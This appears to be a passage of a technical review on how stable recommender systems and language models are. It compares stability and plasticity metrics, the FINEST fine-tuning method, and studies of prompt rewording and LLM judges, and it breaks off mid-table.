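*Toward Better Interactions in Recommender Systems*, by Zhao, Adomavicius and colleagues, describes an experiment that 987 users of the film site MovieLens joined in spring 2016. One version of the recommender moved films down the list once they had appeared three times, and reordered the list whenever the user returned to the home page. About 22% of the users given this version switched it off, compared with 9% in the control group. Yet the group as a whole was more active, averaging 21.7 ratings, clicks and wish-list additions in half a month, compared with 11.9.

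A second version reordered the list only between visits. It didn't significantly increase the share of users who switched it off, but its users reported more confusion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these users noticed the changes and couldn't connect them with anything they had done. Users of both versions also found the recommendations less accurate. Their satisfaction didn't differ significantly from the control group's, but with only 92 complete survey responses across six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

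Neither study isolates the effect of arbitrary change. Zhao and colleagues replaced films the model ranked highly with films it ranked lower, so the new lists may have been worse as well as different. A cleaner experiment would keep half the users on the current model and move the other half to a copy retrained on the same data with a new random seed. If the two models were equally accurate, any difference in satisfaction would be due to the change itself.

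Meyer and colleagues asked members of the public about multiplicity in eight kinds of decision, none involving a recommender system. Learning about multiplicity made participants more likely to consider the outcomes unfair, but not more likely to consider the use of a model inappropriate. They strongly opposed both ignoring disagreement between models and settling it at random, and preferred to leave disputed cases to a human expert. A service that recommends treatments or loans could follow this preference by retraining its model several times and sending the cases where the resulting models disagree to an expert, but this would hardly be worth the expense for film recommendations.

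### Measuring adaptation as well

*Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* proposes a second score that a recommender can't earn by standing still. Plasticity is its ability to learn new patterns. The procedure is:

1. Split the data into an older period and a newer one of equal length.
2. Pick half the items in the newer period at random and give them new IDs, so that the recommender treats them as new items.
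3. Hold back test interactions from both periods.
4. Train one model on the older period and a second on both.
5. Measure the accuracy of both models on both sets of test interactions.

If $S_{m,p}$ is the accuracy of model $m$ on period $p$, the two scores are

$$\text{Stability} = 1 - (S_{1,1} - S_{2,1}), \qquad \text{Plasticity} = S_{2,2} - S_{1,2}$$

Suppose the first model scores 0.30 on the older period and 0.05 on the newer one, and the second scores 0.28 on the older period and 0.25 on the newer one. Stability is then 0.98 and plasticity is 0.20. If the shop never updates its list, the two models are identical, so stability is 1 and plasticity is 0.

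The researchers tried this on five-star Goodreads book reviews by 1,488 users, with 2013 as the older period and 2014 as the newer one. They measured accuracy as the share of users whose held-back book appeared in the top 20.

| Algorithm | Type | Stability | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKNN | Nearest neighbours (similar users) | 1.038 | 0.180 |
| NeuMF | Neural network with latent factors | 1.008 | 0.276 |
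| BPRMF | Matrix factorization with latent factors | 0.989 | 0.283 |

The nearest-neighbour method was the most stable and the least adaptive. The researchers speculate that it essentially memorizes interactions, so new data don't replace old information, whereas a latent-factor model has to fit everything into a limited set of learned numbers that describe each user and item.

The plasticity gap is large, since 0.10 corresponds to about 150 of the 1,488 users. The stability differences are much smaller, with NeuMF gaining about 12 users on the older test data and BPRMF losing about 16. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and a new seed might reverse the two models' order on stability.

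This study measures accuracy on older data, so its results do not necessarily contradict those of two studies that measured changes in the output. Adomavicius and Zhang found that neighbourhood methods were by far the least stable. Lathia and colleagues also found, in simulated weekly retraining on Netflix ratings, that nearest-neighbour lists changed more than those from SVD.

The researchers call their results preliminary and are reconsidering the 50% relabelling, which may have had less effect than they expected. The second model also has an unfair advantage on the older test data, because its training data includes what users did later. The researchers think this advantage is unlikely to change the order of the algorithms but say it could introduce bias.

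Relabelling also imitates a changing catalogue better than it imitates changing tastes. A reader who liked a crime series in 2013 may still like it in 2014, but now half the books have new IDs. The first model can't recommend those books at all, so part of the plasticity score only reflects the second model's training on the new IDs. Testing adaptation to new tastes would require users whose choices really changed, such as new parents who start buying prams.

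### FINEST

FINEST tries to raise the stability score directly. It takes a trained sequential recommender and trains it further, with a penalty for departing from its original lists:

1. Save the original model's ranking for every training example, which consists of part of a user's history and the item that came next.
2. At the start of each pass through the data, choose 1% of interactions at random. Delete each one, replace its item with the least popular item, or insert the least popular item before it.
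3. Compute the usual next-item error, $\mathcal{L}$, on the perturbed data.
4. Compute the penalty on the examples left unperturbed in this pass.
5. Adjust the model to reduce both, and repeat for 50 passes.

Let $i_1, \dots, i_{2K}$ be the first $2K$ items in a saved ranking, and $s(i)$ the score that the model now gives item $i$. The penalty for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REG}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \max\big(s(i_{k+1}) - s(i_k) + \lambda_1,\, 0\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(s(i_{k+K}) - s(i_k) + \lambda_2,\, 0\big)$$

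and the total loss, with the penalty added up over examples, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FINEST}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{REG}}$$

The first sum keeps the top $K$ items in their old order. The second pushes the next $K$ items below them. The margins $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, both 0.1 in the experiments, require a clear gap between scores, which makes near-ties less likely.

Suppose $K = 2$, the saved ranking is A, B, C, D, and the current scores are 0.50, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.30. B now scores higher than A, which adds 0.55 − 0.50 + 0.1 = 0.15 to the penalty. C is below A but within the margin, which adds 0.48 − 0.50 + 0.1 = 0.08. D is more than the margin below B, so it adds nothing, and the total penalty is 0.23.

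The formula never compares C with B. With scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the penalty is therefore zero even though C has replaced B in the top two. This hardly matters in the experiments because they use the first 200 items, so $K$ is 100 and the first sum alone protects the order of the top ten.

Oh and colleagues tested FINEST by perturbing 0.1% of the training interactions. These are the results for random deletions on LastFM, with accuracy measured without perturbation:

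| Model | Jaccard@10 before | Jaccard@10 with FINEST | MRR before | MRR with FINEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiSASRec | 0.275 | 0.659 | 0.154 | 0.164 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.316 | 0.482 | 0.158 | 0.168 |
| LSTM | 0.269 | 0.590 | 0.156 | 0.169 |

For TiSASRec, the average number of items that stayed in the top ten rose from at most 4.3 to at most 7.9. The best of the five alternative fine-tuning methods reached a Jaccard similarity of only 0.302.

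Another experiment suggests that FINEST's stability and accuracy gains come mostly from different parts of the method, so more stable lists are not necessarily more accurate. The researchers removed parts of FINEST and tested BERT4Rec against deletions chosen by CASPER. The full method raised Jaccard similarity from 0.316 to 0.476, compared with 0.435 for the penalty alone and 0.366 for training on perturbed data without the penalty. The penalty therefore produced most of the stability gain. Training on perturbed data without the penalty produced most of the accuracy gain, raising MRR from 0.158 to 0.167, compared with 0.168 for the full method.

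### What the higher score is worth

FINEST trains the model on almost the same quantity that the test measures, so a higher score is expected. The significance of that score depends on where the reference lists come from. If the models for the original and perturbed data start from the same base model, they learn to copy the same lists, and with a strong enough penalty their similarity would approach 1 whatever the data contained. The improvement is much more impressive if each starts from its own, separately trained base model. Which setup was used is unclear from the description of the experiment.

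The reference lists are also partly random. With another seed, the base model would probably have produced different lists, and FINEST would have preserved those instead. In the earlier notation, where an item's score is $m(D) + \epsilon(D,z)$, the penalty preserves the random part $\epsilon$ as well as $m(D)$, the part that the data support.

Anchoring the new model to yesterday's lists may be good enough for a shop that retrains every night, because it reduces how much the lists change, whether or not yesterday's were the best possible. It does little for the patient in the first example, who would still receive whichever treatment the first training run happened to favour.

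To check how arbitrary the result is, a tester can apply FINEST to two base models trained with different seeds and compare their final lists. If these are no more alike than the base models' lists, FINEST has only kept each model close to its own original recommendations. The plasticity test is also worth running before and after fine-tuning, because penalizing changes from the old lists could slow the model's response to changes in users' tastes.

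### Smoothing, averaging and steadier inputs

Adomavicius and Zhang proposed a remedy called iterative smoothing, which makes a system's predicted ratings more consistent with one another. It predicts every missing rating, adds the predictions to the real ratings and retrains, repeating this cycle several times. The original version needs a separate model for each missing rating, or about 1.5 million models per round on MovieLens 100K. A simplified version needs one model per round.

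The simplified version cut the shift in predictions by an average of 55% for the neighbourhood methods and 14% for SVD and the baseline. This method also trains the system for the test, because both feed the system's predictions back into it. The drop in error on real, held-back ratings is more persuasive. It occurred in all 12 combinations of algorithm and dataset and averaged 1.4%.

Averaging several models reduces random variation in the scores. If an item's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average over 25 models has a standard deviation of only 0.01, but training takes 25 times as much compute. Bagging is a form of averaging in which each model trains on a random sample of the records, drawn with replacement. Any one record is missing from about 37% of the samples, so deleting it can't affect the models trained on those samples.

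*Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* cites a proof that bagging makes any algorithm's scores stable if the scores are bounded. The proof guarantees a limit on how much the scores change when a record is deleted, except for a set share of deletions that may exceed it. If that share stays fixed, the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so 100 times as many records make it one-tenth as large. Items with nearly tied scores can still swap places.

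The paper's method deals with this by adding near-tied items to the list. It returns exactly k items at least as often as any other method that gives the same protection, always includes the ordinary top k, and treats all items alike. But a page with room for only 20 films can't show a 21st, so the service would still have to choose among the near-tied items.

A low score sometimes comes from unstable input data. *Fortress* (Jagre, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model at Apple that scores how relevant an app is to a search query. The model uses about 25 features, some of them based on users' clicks and searches, and its scores fluctuate because these features are updated often. The researchers trained the model on snapshots of the same query-app pairs from different dates, then removed the most volatile features if doing so improved accuracy.

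Compared with training on a single snapshot, this reduced the number of apps that appeared in the final results on one date but not on another by 25.8%. Almost all the improvement in score stability came from using several snapshots, and the effect of removing features was smaller than the margin of error. Dropping all the click and search features would have made the scores even more stable but clearly less accurate.

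With Fortress, accuracy rose slightly, from 0.957 to 0.960, where 1 is perfect. The researchers measured accuracy against people's judgements of each app's relevance, so the added stability didn't come from copying an earlier model's arbitrary choices.

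## Why generative models are tested differently

Recommenders choose from a fixed catalogue, whereas generative models produce new content. Most robustness tests for generative models involve language models, which write text in response to a prompt. Testers usually reword the prompt without changing its meaning and check whether the answer is still correct.

### A replaced film and a reworded question

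Suppose Ana has watched 40 films on a streaming service. A tester replaces one of them, a heist film, with a romantic comedy and reruns her recommendations. Another tester asks a chatbot "What is the capital of Australia?" and then "Which city is Australia's capital?"

The chatbot's tester knows that both questions have the same answer, Canberra, so a wrong answer to either is a failure. Nobody knows exactly how Ana's list should change, because one interaction can't be a paraphrase of another. A romantic comedy is different evidence about Ana's taste, so some change in the list may be reasonable. Rewording a question therefore has a strict metamorphic relation (the answer stays the same), while replacing a film has at most a loose one.

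The strict rule holds only if the new wording keeps the meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. A language model checked 2,400 altered questions for the paper and found five failures, which occurred where a change hit a crucial word, as when a program breaks up "greater than" in a maths question. The definition still allows large changes. By default, the paper's typo program gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, a much heavier edit than one stray click.

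The outputs also have to be compared differently. Ana's two lists contain items from the same catalogue, so a program can count how many they share. The chatbot might reply "Canberra" the first time and "It's Canberra, although many people guess Sydney" the second. The replies have only one word in common, but both are right. The tester needs a way to decide whether two texts give the same answer, such as a rule that extracts the answer, a person, or a second language model. All of these make mistakes, which can look like instability in the chatbot.

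Randomness in a recommender comes mainly from training, and once trained, the recommender normally returns the same list for the same history. A language model usually picks each piece of text at random from a set of likely continuations, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random these picks are, and at zero the model always takes the most likely continuation. Even then, small differences in how the hardware groups and processes requests can change the answer.

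In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 answers to each. Repeated sampling accounted for 34% of the variance in the number of ideas, and the prompt for only 4%. For originality, sampling accounted for 11% and the prompt for 36%. Half the prompts used deliberately different strategies, such as telling the model to act as a highly creative person, so the 36% doesn't measure sensitivity to harmless rewording. The sampling figures still show that one answer per prompt is too few for open-ended tasks.

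Someone testing a chatbot can control for sampling by asking the same question several times. This serves the same purpose as the seed baseline, but each repeat takes seconds instead of a training run.

The last difference is who the edit affects. If the streaming service retrains on data in which one of Ana's films has been replaced, Ben's recommendations may change too. In a study by Oh and colleagues, changing a single interaction had such effects. Rewording a question to a chatbot that isn't retrained affects only the answer to that question.

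### Three ways to score reworded prompts

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in four versions, with these results:

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 90 |
| With typos | 84 |
| Paraphrased | 88 |
| In quotation marks | 91 |

If $A_v$ is the accuracy with version $v$, the first two scores are

$$\text{drop} = A_{\text{original}} - \min_v A_v, \qquad \text{spread} = \max_v A_v - \min_v A_v$$

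The drop here is 6 percentage points and the spread is 7. The third score, agreement, is the share of questions that get the same answer in every version. The accuracy figures alone don't determine it. If the model fails on mostly the same questions, as many as 93 of the 100 questions may be consistently right or wrong. If it fails on different questions each time, only 53 are consistently right or wrong. An average can therefore hide instability in a language model, just as it can in a recommender.

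*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) introduced FormatSpread, a program that samples plausible prompt formats and reports the range of accuracy across them. The formats differ only in details such as capital letters, spacing and separators. In one early case, reported in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat were 45 points apart in accuracy, and the worst reached only 9%.

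Romanou and colleagues applied four groups of changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. This table shows the average drop for four of their eight models, in percentage points:

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

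Padding means adding five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. A person would hardly notice, but it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Paraphrasing changes the text much more but barely lowered most models' accuracy. One possible reason is that a language model, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer. A test that uses only machine-written paraphrases could therefore miss problems that users' own wording would cause.

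Each figure in the table is the loss from the most harmful change in its group, not the typical loss. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more. For Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning step by step raised accuracy but reduced the average loss under three word-level changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

### How much of the variation comes from wording

Romanou and colleagues also calculate a brittleness score, which compares the effect of wording with the effect of some questions being harder than others. Let $q_i$ be the share of versions in which the model answers question $i$ correctly. Then

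$$V_{\text{question}} = \text{Var}(q_i), \qquad V_{\text{wording}} = \text{mean of } q_i(1-q_i)$$

$$\text{brittleness} = \frac{V_{\text{wording}}}{V_{\text{question}} + V_{\text{wording}}}$$

A question adds the most to $V_{\text{wording}}$ when the model gets it right in half the versions, and nothing when the model gets it right in all of them or none of them.

Brittleness was around one half for most of the open-weight models (those anyone can download) and above one quarter for the two commercial ones. This sounds alarming, but the score is a share of the variation, and a very accurate model has little variation to share out. Consider two invented models, each tested on 100 questions:

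| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 98 | 50 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Right in half the versions | 2 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 60% |
| Brittleness | 0.51 | 0.21 |

Model B has ten times as many unstable questions but less than half the brittleness. The brittleness score is useful for studying what a benchmark measures, but it is a poor guide to which model a user should trust. It can also overstate the effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so any random variation between answers counts as sensitivity to the prompt, which is why they describe their wording component as an upper bound.

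Wording can also change which model ranks best. In the same study, a single type of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. Across 34 models and about 53,000 questions with five paraphrases each, accuracy fell significantly but rankings stayed fairly stable.

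The two results are compatible. The 34 models ranged in average accuracy from 24% to 87%, and a few points rarely reverse a gap of that kind. Romanou and colleagues compared fewer models and counted any change in order, even if just two neighbours swapped places. They also used typos and padding. Adding quotation marks or line breaks disturbed the rankings most, with a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.67 between the original and altered rankings when the prompt contained no worked examples. (A correlation of 1 means an identical order, and one swap of neighbours among six models gives 0.94.)

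### Agreement between answers

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, with 24 configurations per question. These included paraphrases, random added text, different worked examples and different temperatures. The paper uses a strict measure of agreement, in which a question counts as robust only if all 24 answers agree.

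On IMDB, where the task is to tell whether a film review is positive or negative, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave consistent answers to between 81% and 94% of questions. The paper compares this with the agreement expected if errors fell at random. A model with 97% accuracy would then answer all 24 versions correctly with a probability of

$$0.97^{24} = 0.48$$

The models did much better than this baseline, but it is easy to beat. A model that misjudges the same three reviews out of 100 every time is 97% accurate and perfectly consistent. Beating the baseline mainly shows that errors cluster on particular questions, as we would expect if some are harder than others.

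Across all combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. The paper concludes that robustness largely follows from mastering a task and may need less separate attention. In one of the exceptions, two versions of gpt-oss differed by one point in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

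When each question has one right answer, a model that is highly accurate with two wordings must usually give the same answer to both. If it is 97% accurate with each wording, it must answer at least 94% of the questions correctly both times. High accuracy doesn't guarantee similar consistency in recommenders. If each user has one relevant test item, a recommender could keep a perfect Recall@10 after an input edit and still replace the other nine items in every user's top ten.

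### The dispute over scoring

Some researchers argue that the scoring method causes much of the measured sensitivity. For multiple-choice questions, many benchmarks compare the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and ignore its full answer. If the prompt makes the model likely to start with "The answer is", all four letters may have tiny probabilities, and the largest is weak evidence of what the model would have answered. Rules that search the answer for an exact phrase can also produce wrong scores, because they may reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly.

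Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates per benchmark. They scored the answers with the usual rules and then with a language model that compared each answer with the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (They also give a range of 0.17 for the judge's scores, which must be a mistake, because 12 values with that range have a standard deviation of at least 0.035. A range of 0.017 would fit.)

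The judge also made model rankings more consistent between templates, as measured by the average rank correlation in the table. The first three rows compare the same four open-weight models under both methods, and the last row uses all seven models.

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
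| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The MATH result is strong evidence for their argument. MATH's scoring program has careful rules for recognizing equivalent mathematical expressions, so a judge had little sensitivity left to remove. On GPQA Diamond, however, the rankings changed considerably between templates even with the judge.

For each benchmark, people also scored one model's answers to 50 questions. For 73% of the questions, the answer was right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12, which Hua and colleagues see as confirmation that templates matter little. For the other 27%, the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA Diamond, this happened with nearly half the questions. The scoring method can explain why average accuracy varied so much in earlier studies, but individual answers still change between right and wrong when people do the scoring.

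Vague prompts are another source of apparent sensitivity. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared minimal prompts with ones that state the task and the allowed answers. A model given only a film review may continue the review instead of classifying it. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points across ten minimal prompts but by only 2 to 3 points across ten clear ones. Clear instructions didn't always help, and on a news dataset they sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding two worked examples for each possible answer reduced the variation most consistently.

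These explanations don't cover everything. Romanou and colleagues later told models to reply with the letter of the answer and scored what the models wrote, yet typos still lowered every model's score by several points. The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and answer format but didn't test typos, and Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrasing had little effect on most models. Current models probably cope well with clear paraphrases and less well with damaged text. Some of the drop in scores from padding could still be a scoring problem, which a tester can check by counting the answers that the scoring program fails to read.

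### When the judge is sensitive too

Using a language model as a judge introduces another prompt, the one that tells the judge what to do. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judge models on 880 items. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both with a request to answer yes or no. To separate wording from random variation, they also gave each judge the identical instruction twice:

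$$\text{effect of wording} = \text{agreement across wordings} - \text{agreement on repeats}$$

Rewording reduced agreement by 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The drop was 6 points for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Many of the models come from the same developers and may share weaknesses. When the researchers allowed for this, only the drops for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded the 2-point threshold they had set for a meaningful difference.

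Two judges' coherence ratings show why the repeats are necessary:

| Judge | Same instruction twice | Reworded instruction | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 67% | −33 points |
| A version of DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63% | 63% | about 0 |

The DeepSeek judge appears unaffected by rewording only because its ratings vary so much even without it, a problem that GRU4Rec's lists on Foursquare New York also had. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about a judge on any task where it repeats its earlier verdict less than 90% of the time.

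A smaller experiment in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had a similar result. When the judging prompt was replaced with an equivalent one, one model chose a different response as the better one on two of ten questions, and another model did so on three.

None of this refutes Hua and colleagues' findings. Their judge model was given the correct answer and essentially the same instructions throughout, so its sensitivity to wording couldn't create differences between templates. A second judge model gave almost identical results. Sensitivity to wording is a greater risk when the judge has no correct answer to compare with, as when it rates a summary or an explanation.

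### Where the contrast weakens

Language models don't always produce free text. A multiple-choice answer is one of four letters, so a program can check whether two answers match exactly. Other tasks produce a top-k list. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), language models chose the top 20 genes from a table of experimental results, and the researchers compared the lists by Jaccard similarity. For some models, two similar prompts gave lists with almost nothing in common, although each prompt gave very stable lists when repeated. Repeating the same prompt would not have revealed this difference. However, the two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the change may have been a correct response to different instructions. Language models that recommend products are likewise both generative models and recommendation systems.

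If a recommender reads product descriptions, a tester can reword one and expect nearly the same list, just as with a question put to a generative model. Recommenders can also be random, since one that breaks ties at random can return different lists for the same history.

If a company trains a generative model further on users' conversations, one person's conversation changes the model that answers everyone else, and small differences can grow during training as they do in a recommender. A tester could test for this by removing one conversation, retraining the model and comparing the two versions' answers to a fixed set of questions. Even a few such runs could be very expensive for a large model, but the test is feasible for a small model or a short period of extra training.

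The same issue arises when developers try to reduce prompt sensitivity. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* distinguishes remedies that leave the model's weights unchanged from those that change them in training. Evaluating the second kind requires comparing separately trained models, and some of the difference between them may come from the random seed. A tester cannot rule this out by rewording prompts for just one model trained without the remedy and one trained with it.

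### Using one test on the other kind of system

In *RobustExplain*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied a recommender-style test to free text. They edited users' shopping histories and asked four language models to explain why a shop was recommending a given product. They then compared the explanations from before and after each edit, using a weighted average of shared words, shared keywords, shared phrases and similarity in length.

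The average score was 0.51 out of 1, which the researchers interpret as moderate robustness. But the score barely depended on the size of the edit. It was 0.538 after adding one random item to the history and 0.526 after adding five. The researchers suggest that the models rely on a user's broad preferences. Or two explanations of the same recommendation may usually share only about half their wording, even if the history stays the same. We can't tell, because the researchers report no scores for repeated explanations from an unedited history. If such repeats scored 0.54, the edits would have had almost no effect.

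The measure also penalizes reasonable changes. In one example, a model explained a skincare recommendation by citing the user's interest in beauty products. After the researchers added sports items to the user's history, the explanation also mentioned an active lifestyle. The new explanation describes the new history accurately, but it lowers the score. A better test would generate several explanations from each history and have a judge check whether they give the same main reason and whether that reason fits the history.

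Exact list comparison can also mislead when a language model does the ranking. In *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, 46.1% of one model's rankings repeated or reversed the order of the candidates in the prompt. If the model kept doing this after an edit to the user's history, those rankings would look perfectly stable.

Prompt tests cause different problems when testers apply them to recommenders. Requiring the output to stay the same means treating Ana's romantic comedy as a paraphrase of the heist film. The test would then count adapting to new behaviour as a fault, although *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* rewards it as plasticity.

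Strict agreement is also far too harsh for lists. Suppose four out of five single-film edits leave Ana's top ten exactly as it was, and the fifth swaps the last two films. If the edits act independently, the probability that 24 of them all leave the list unchanged is

$$0.8^{24} = 0.005$$

A very stable recommender would therefore score close to zero, while overlap@10 would be 1 after every edit.

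A prompt-style test of Ana's history would also miss any effect on Ben, because the tester never retrains the model.

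## Testing language models that make recommendations

A language model that recommends films can change its list because it samples words at random, because someone rewords the prompt, or because the user's history changes. A tester who edits a history and compares just two lists can't tell how much of the difference comes from the edit.

### How titles and codes become items

In the simplest design, the prompt contains the user's history as text, and the model writes titles from memory. It may invent a film or suggest one that the service doesn't carry, so a program has to match each title to the catalogue. In *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Gan and Dong (2026) ask the model for 30 titles. They standardize capital letters, punctuation and release years, then look for exact matches, followed by approximate ones. They remove duplicates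 before comparing lists of 20.

Errors in matching titles can look like instability. If the model writes "Se7en" in one list and "Seven" in the next, and the matching program recognizes only one spelling, the film seems to disappear. A matching rule that is too loose can hide a real change, such as when it ignores release years and treats the 1954 film *Sabrina* and its 1995 remake as the same film.

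When a language model works as a re-ranker, its prompt lists the candidates, often labelled A, B, C and so on. The model can still skip or repeat some. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* repaired 337 of 45,163 rankings by adding the missing labels at the end. Frequent repairs can inflate stability, because two failed answers may turn into the same default list. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025) found that prompts that didn't improve accuracy often led to incomplete rankings or the wrong format, so it helps to count repairs separately for each wording.

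Other models recommend items by generating codes instead of titles. *LEGIT* (2026) describes these systems as giving each item a short sequence of tokens, called a Semantic ID. Recent industrial versions start from a pretrained language model and add the codes to its vocabulary. The input usually gives the user's history as codes too, sometimes with a written request.

A model may generate a code that belongs to no item. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) explains the usual remedy, a prefix tree that stores which tokens can follow each partial code. If the only codes starting with 12-7 are 12-7-3 for a kettle and 12-7-9 for a teapot, the model can continue 12-7 only with 3 or 9. The tree can also leave out products no longer for sale. *Omni-SID* (2026) separately counts invalid codes, duplicates and items the user already has, and treats any empty places in the list as misses when it measures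 accuracy.

### Separating three sources of change

1. Run the original prompt five times.
2. Reword the instruction in several ways without touching the history, and run each version five times.
3. Go back to the original wording, edit one interaction, and run the new prompt five times. Repeat this with several different edits.
4. Calculate the average similarity between lists from the same prompt, and between lists from the original prompt and each changed one.

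Here are some invented results for Ana's top-10 films:

| Lists compared | Overlap@10 |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, repeated | 0.80 |
| Reworded prompt, repeated | 0.76 |
| Edited history, repeated | 0.82 |
| Original and reworded | 0.70 |
| Original and edited history | 0.66 |

The effect of a change is the average similarity within the two groups of lists minus the similarity between them:

$$\text{wording: } \frac{0.80+0.76}{2}-0.70=0.08, \qquad \text{history: } \frac{0.80+0.82}{2}-0.66=0.15$$

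About 1.9 of Ana's ten films change between two runs of the same prompt, so the edit accounts for only about 1.5 of the 3.4 films that differ between an original list and an edited one. Comparing just one list of each would overstate the edit's effect.

The changed prompt also needs to be run more than once. Suppose a model recommends a single film, picking film A 60% of the time and film B 40% of the time, and always picks A after the prompt is edited. Two runs of the original prompt agree with probability 0.52, two runs of the edited prompt always agree, and an original run agrees with an edited run with probability 0.60. Using only the original repeats as the baseline gives 0.52 − 0.60 = −0.08, as if the edit had made the recommendations more alike. Averaging the agreement rates of the two prompts gives a baseline of 0.76 and a difference of 0.76 − 0.60 = 0.16.

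For overlap@k this calculation has a simple meaning. If item $i$ appears in the list with probability $a_i$ before the change and $b_i$ after it, the expected result is

$$\frac{1}{2k}\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2$$

This is zero only if every item is as likely to appear as before. With a few runs per prompt, the estimate can still be slightly negative by chance.

The repeats are necessary even at a temperature of zero. When the uncertainty researchers regenerated 50 of Llama's rankings without random sampling, only 19 matched the stored output exactly.

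A rewording must also keep the whole request, since shortening "a quick vegetarian dinner" to "a dinner" changes the task. *When History Misleads* tests a model that reads both a request and a history by hiding one past interaction at a time and checking whether this helps or hurts the model's prediction of the item the user chose. The effect depends partly on the request. Replacing the request with a generic one reversed the direction of the effect more often than paraphrasing it did, by 17 percentage points for a Llama model and 5 for a Gemma model.

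### ChatGPT in 2024

*Metamorphic Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Recommender System* (November 2024) was an early test with a repeat baseline. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo each user's ratings of 20 films and asked for five recommendations. They then changed the prompt in four ways that should have left the list the same, and ran each version ten times.

| Change | Example | Kendall's tau | RBO | Overlap |
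|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/5 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Multiply the ratings | 4/10 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Shift the ratings | 3/6 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Insert spaces | "re com mender" | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Insert random words | "banana recommender" | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

If overlap means the share of the five recommended films that stay on a user's list, an average of 4.8 films stayed when the prompt was the same, about 4.1 when only the rating scale changed, and 2.4 when spaces broke up the words. The paper doesn't explain how Kendall's tau was computed for lists containing different films, so the overlap column is the easiest to interpret.

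The relations are somewhat inexact. Doubling the ratings turns the lowest one, 1 out of 5, into 2 out of 10, but the new prompt still gives 1 as the lowest possible rating. The example with random words also includes instructions to put one film on each line and leave out explanations. The original prompt is itself confusing, because in its example the user "likes" a film rated 1 out of 5.

In a pilot with unmodified prompts, repeated top-5 lists had an overlap of 0.8146, the same as the figure for multiplied ratings. One of the two figures may be a copying error. If both are right, the effect of multiplying the ratings depends heavily on which baseline is used.

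None of the four changes added or removed a film, so the study measured sampling and presentation but not sensitivity to the history.

### Rewording with current models

Gan and Dong's experiments are much more recent. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B the same 25 films or songs per user and reworded the instruction in three ways. In a separate test they kept the original instruction and added a sentence stating the user's gender, age group or both. They report drift, which is one minus extrapolated RBO with $p = 0.9$. Converted back to similarity with the original list, the averages are:

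| Model | Films, reworded | Films, profile added | Music, reworded | Music, profile added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
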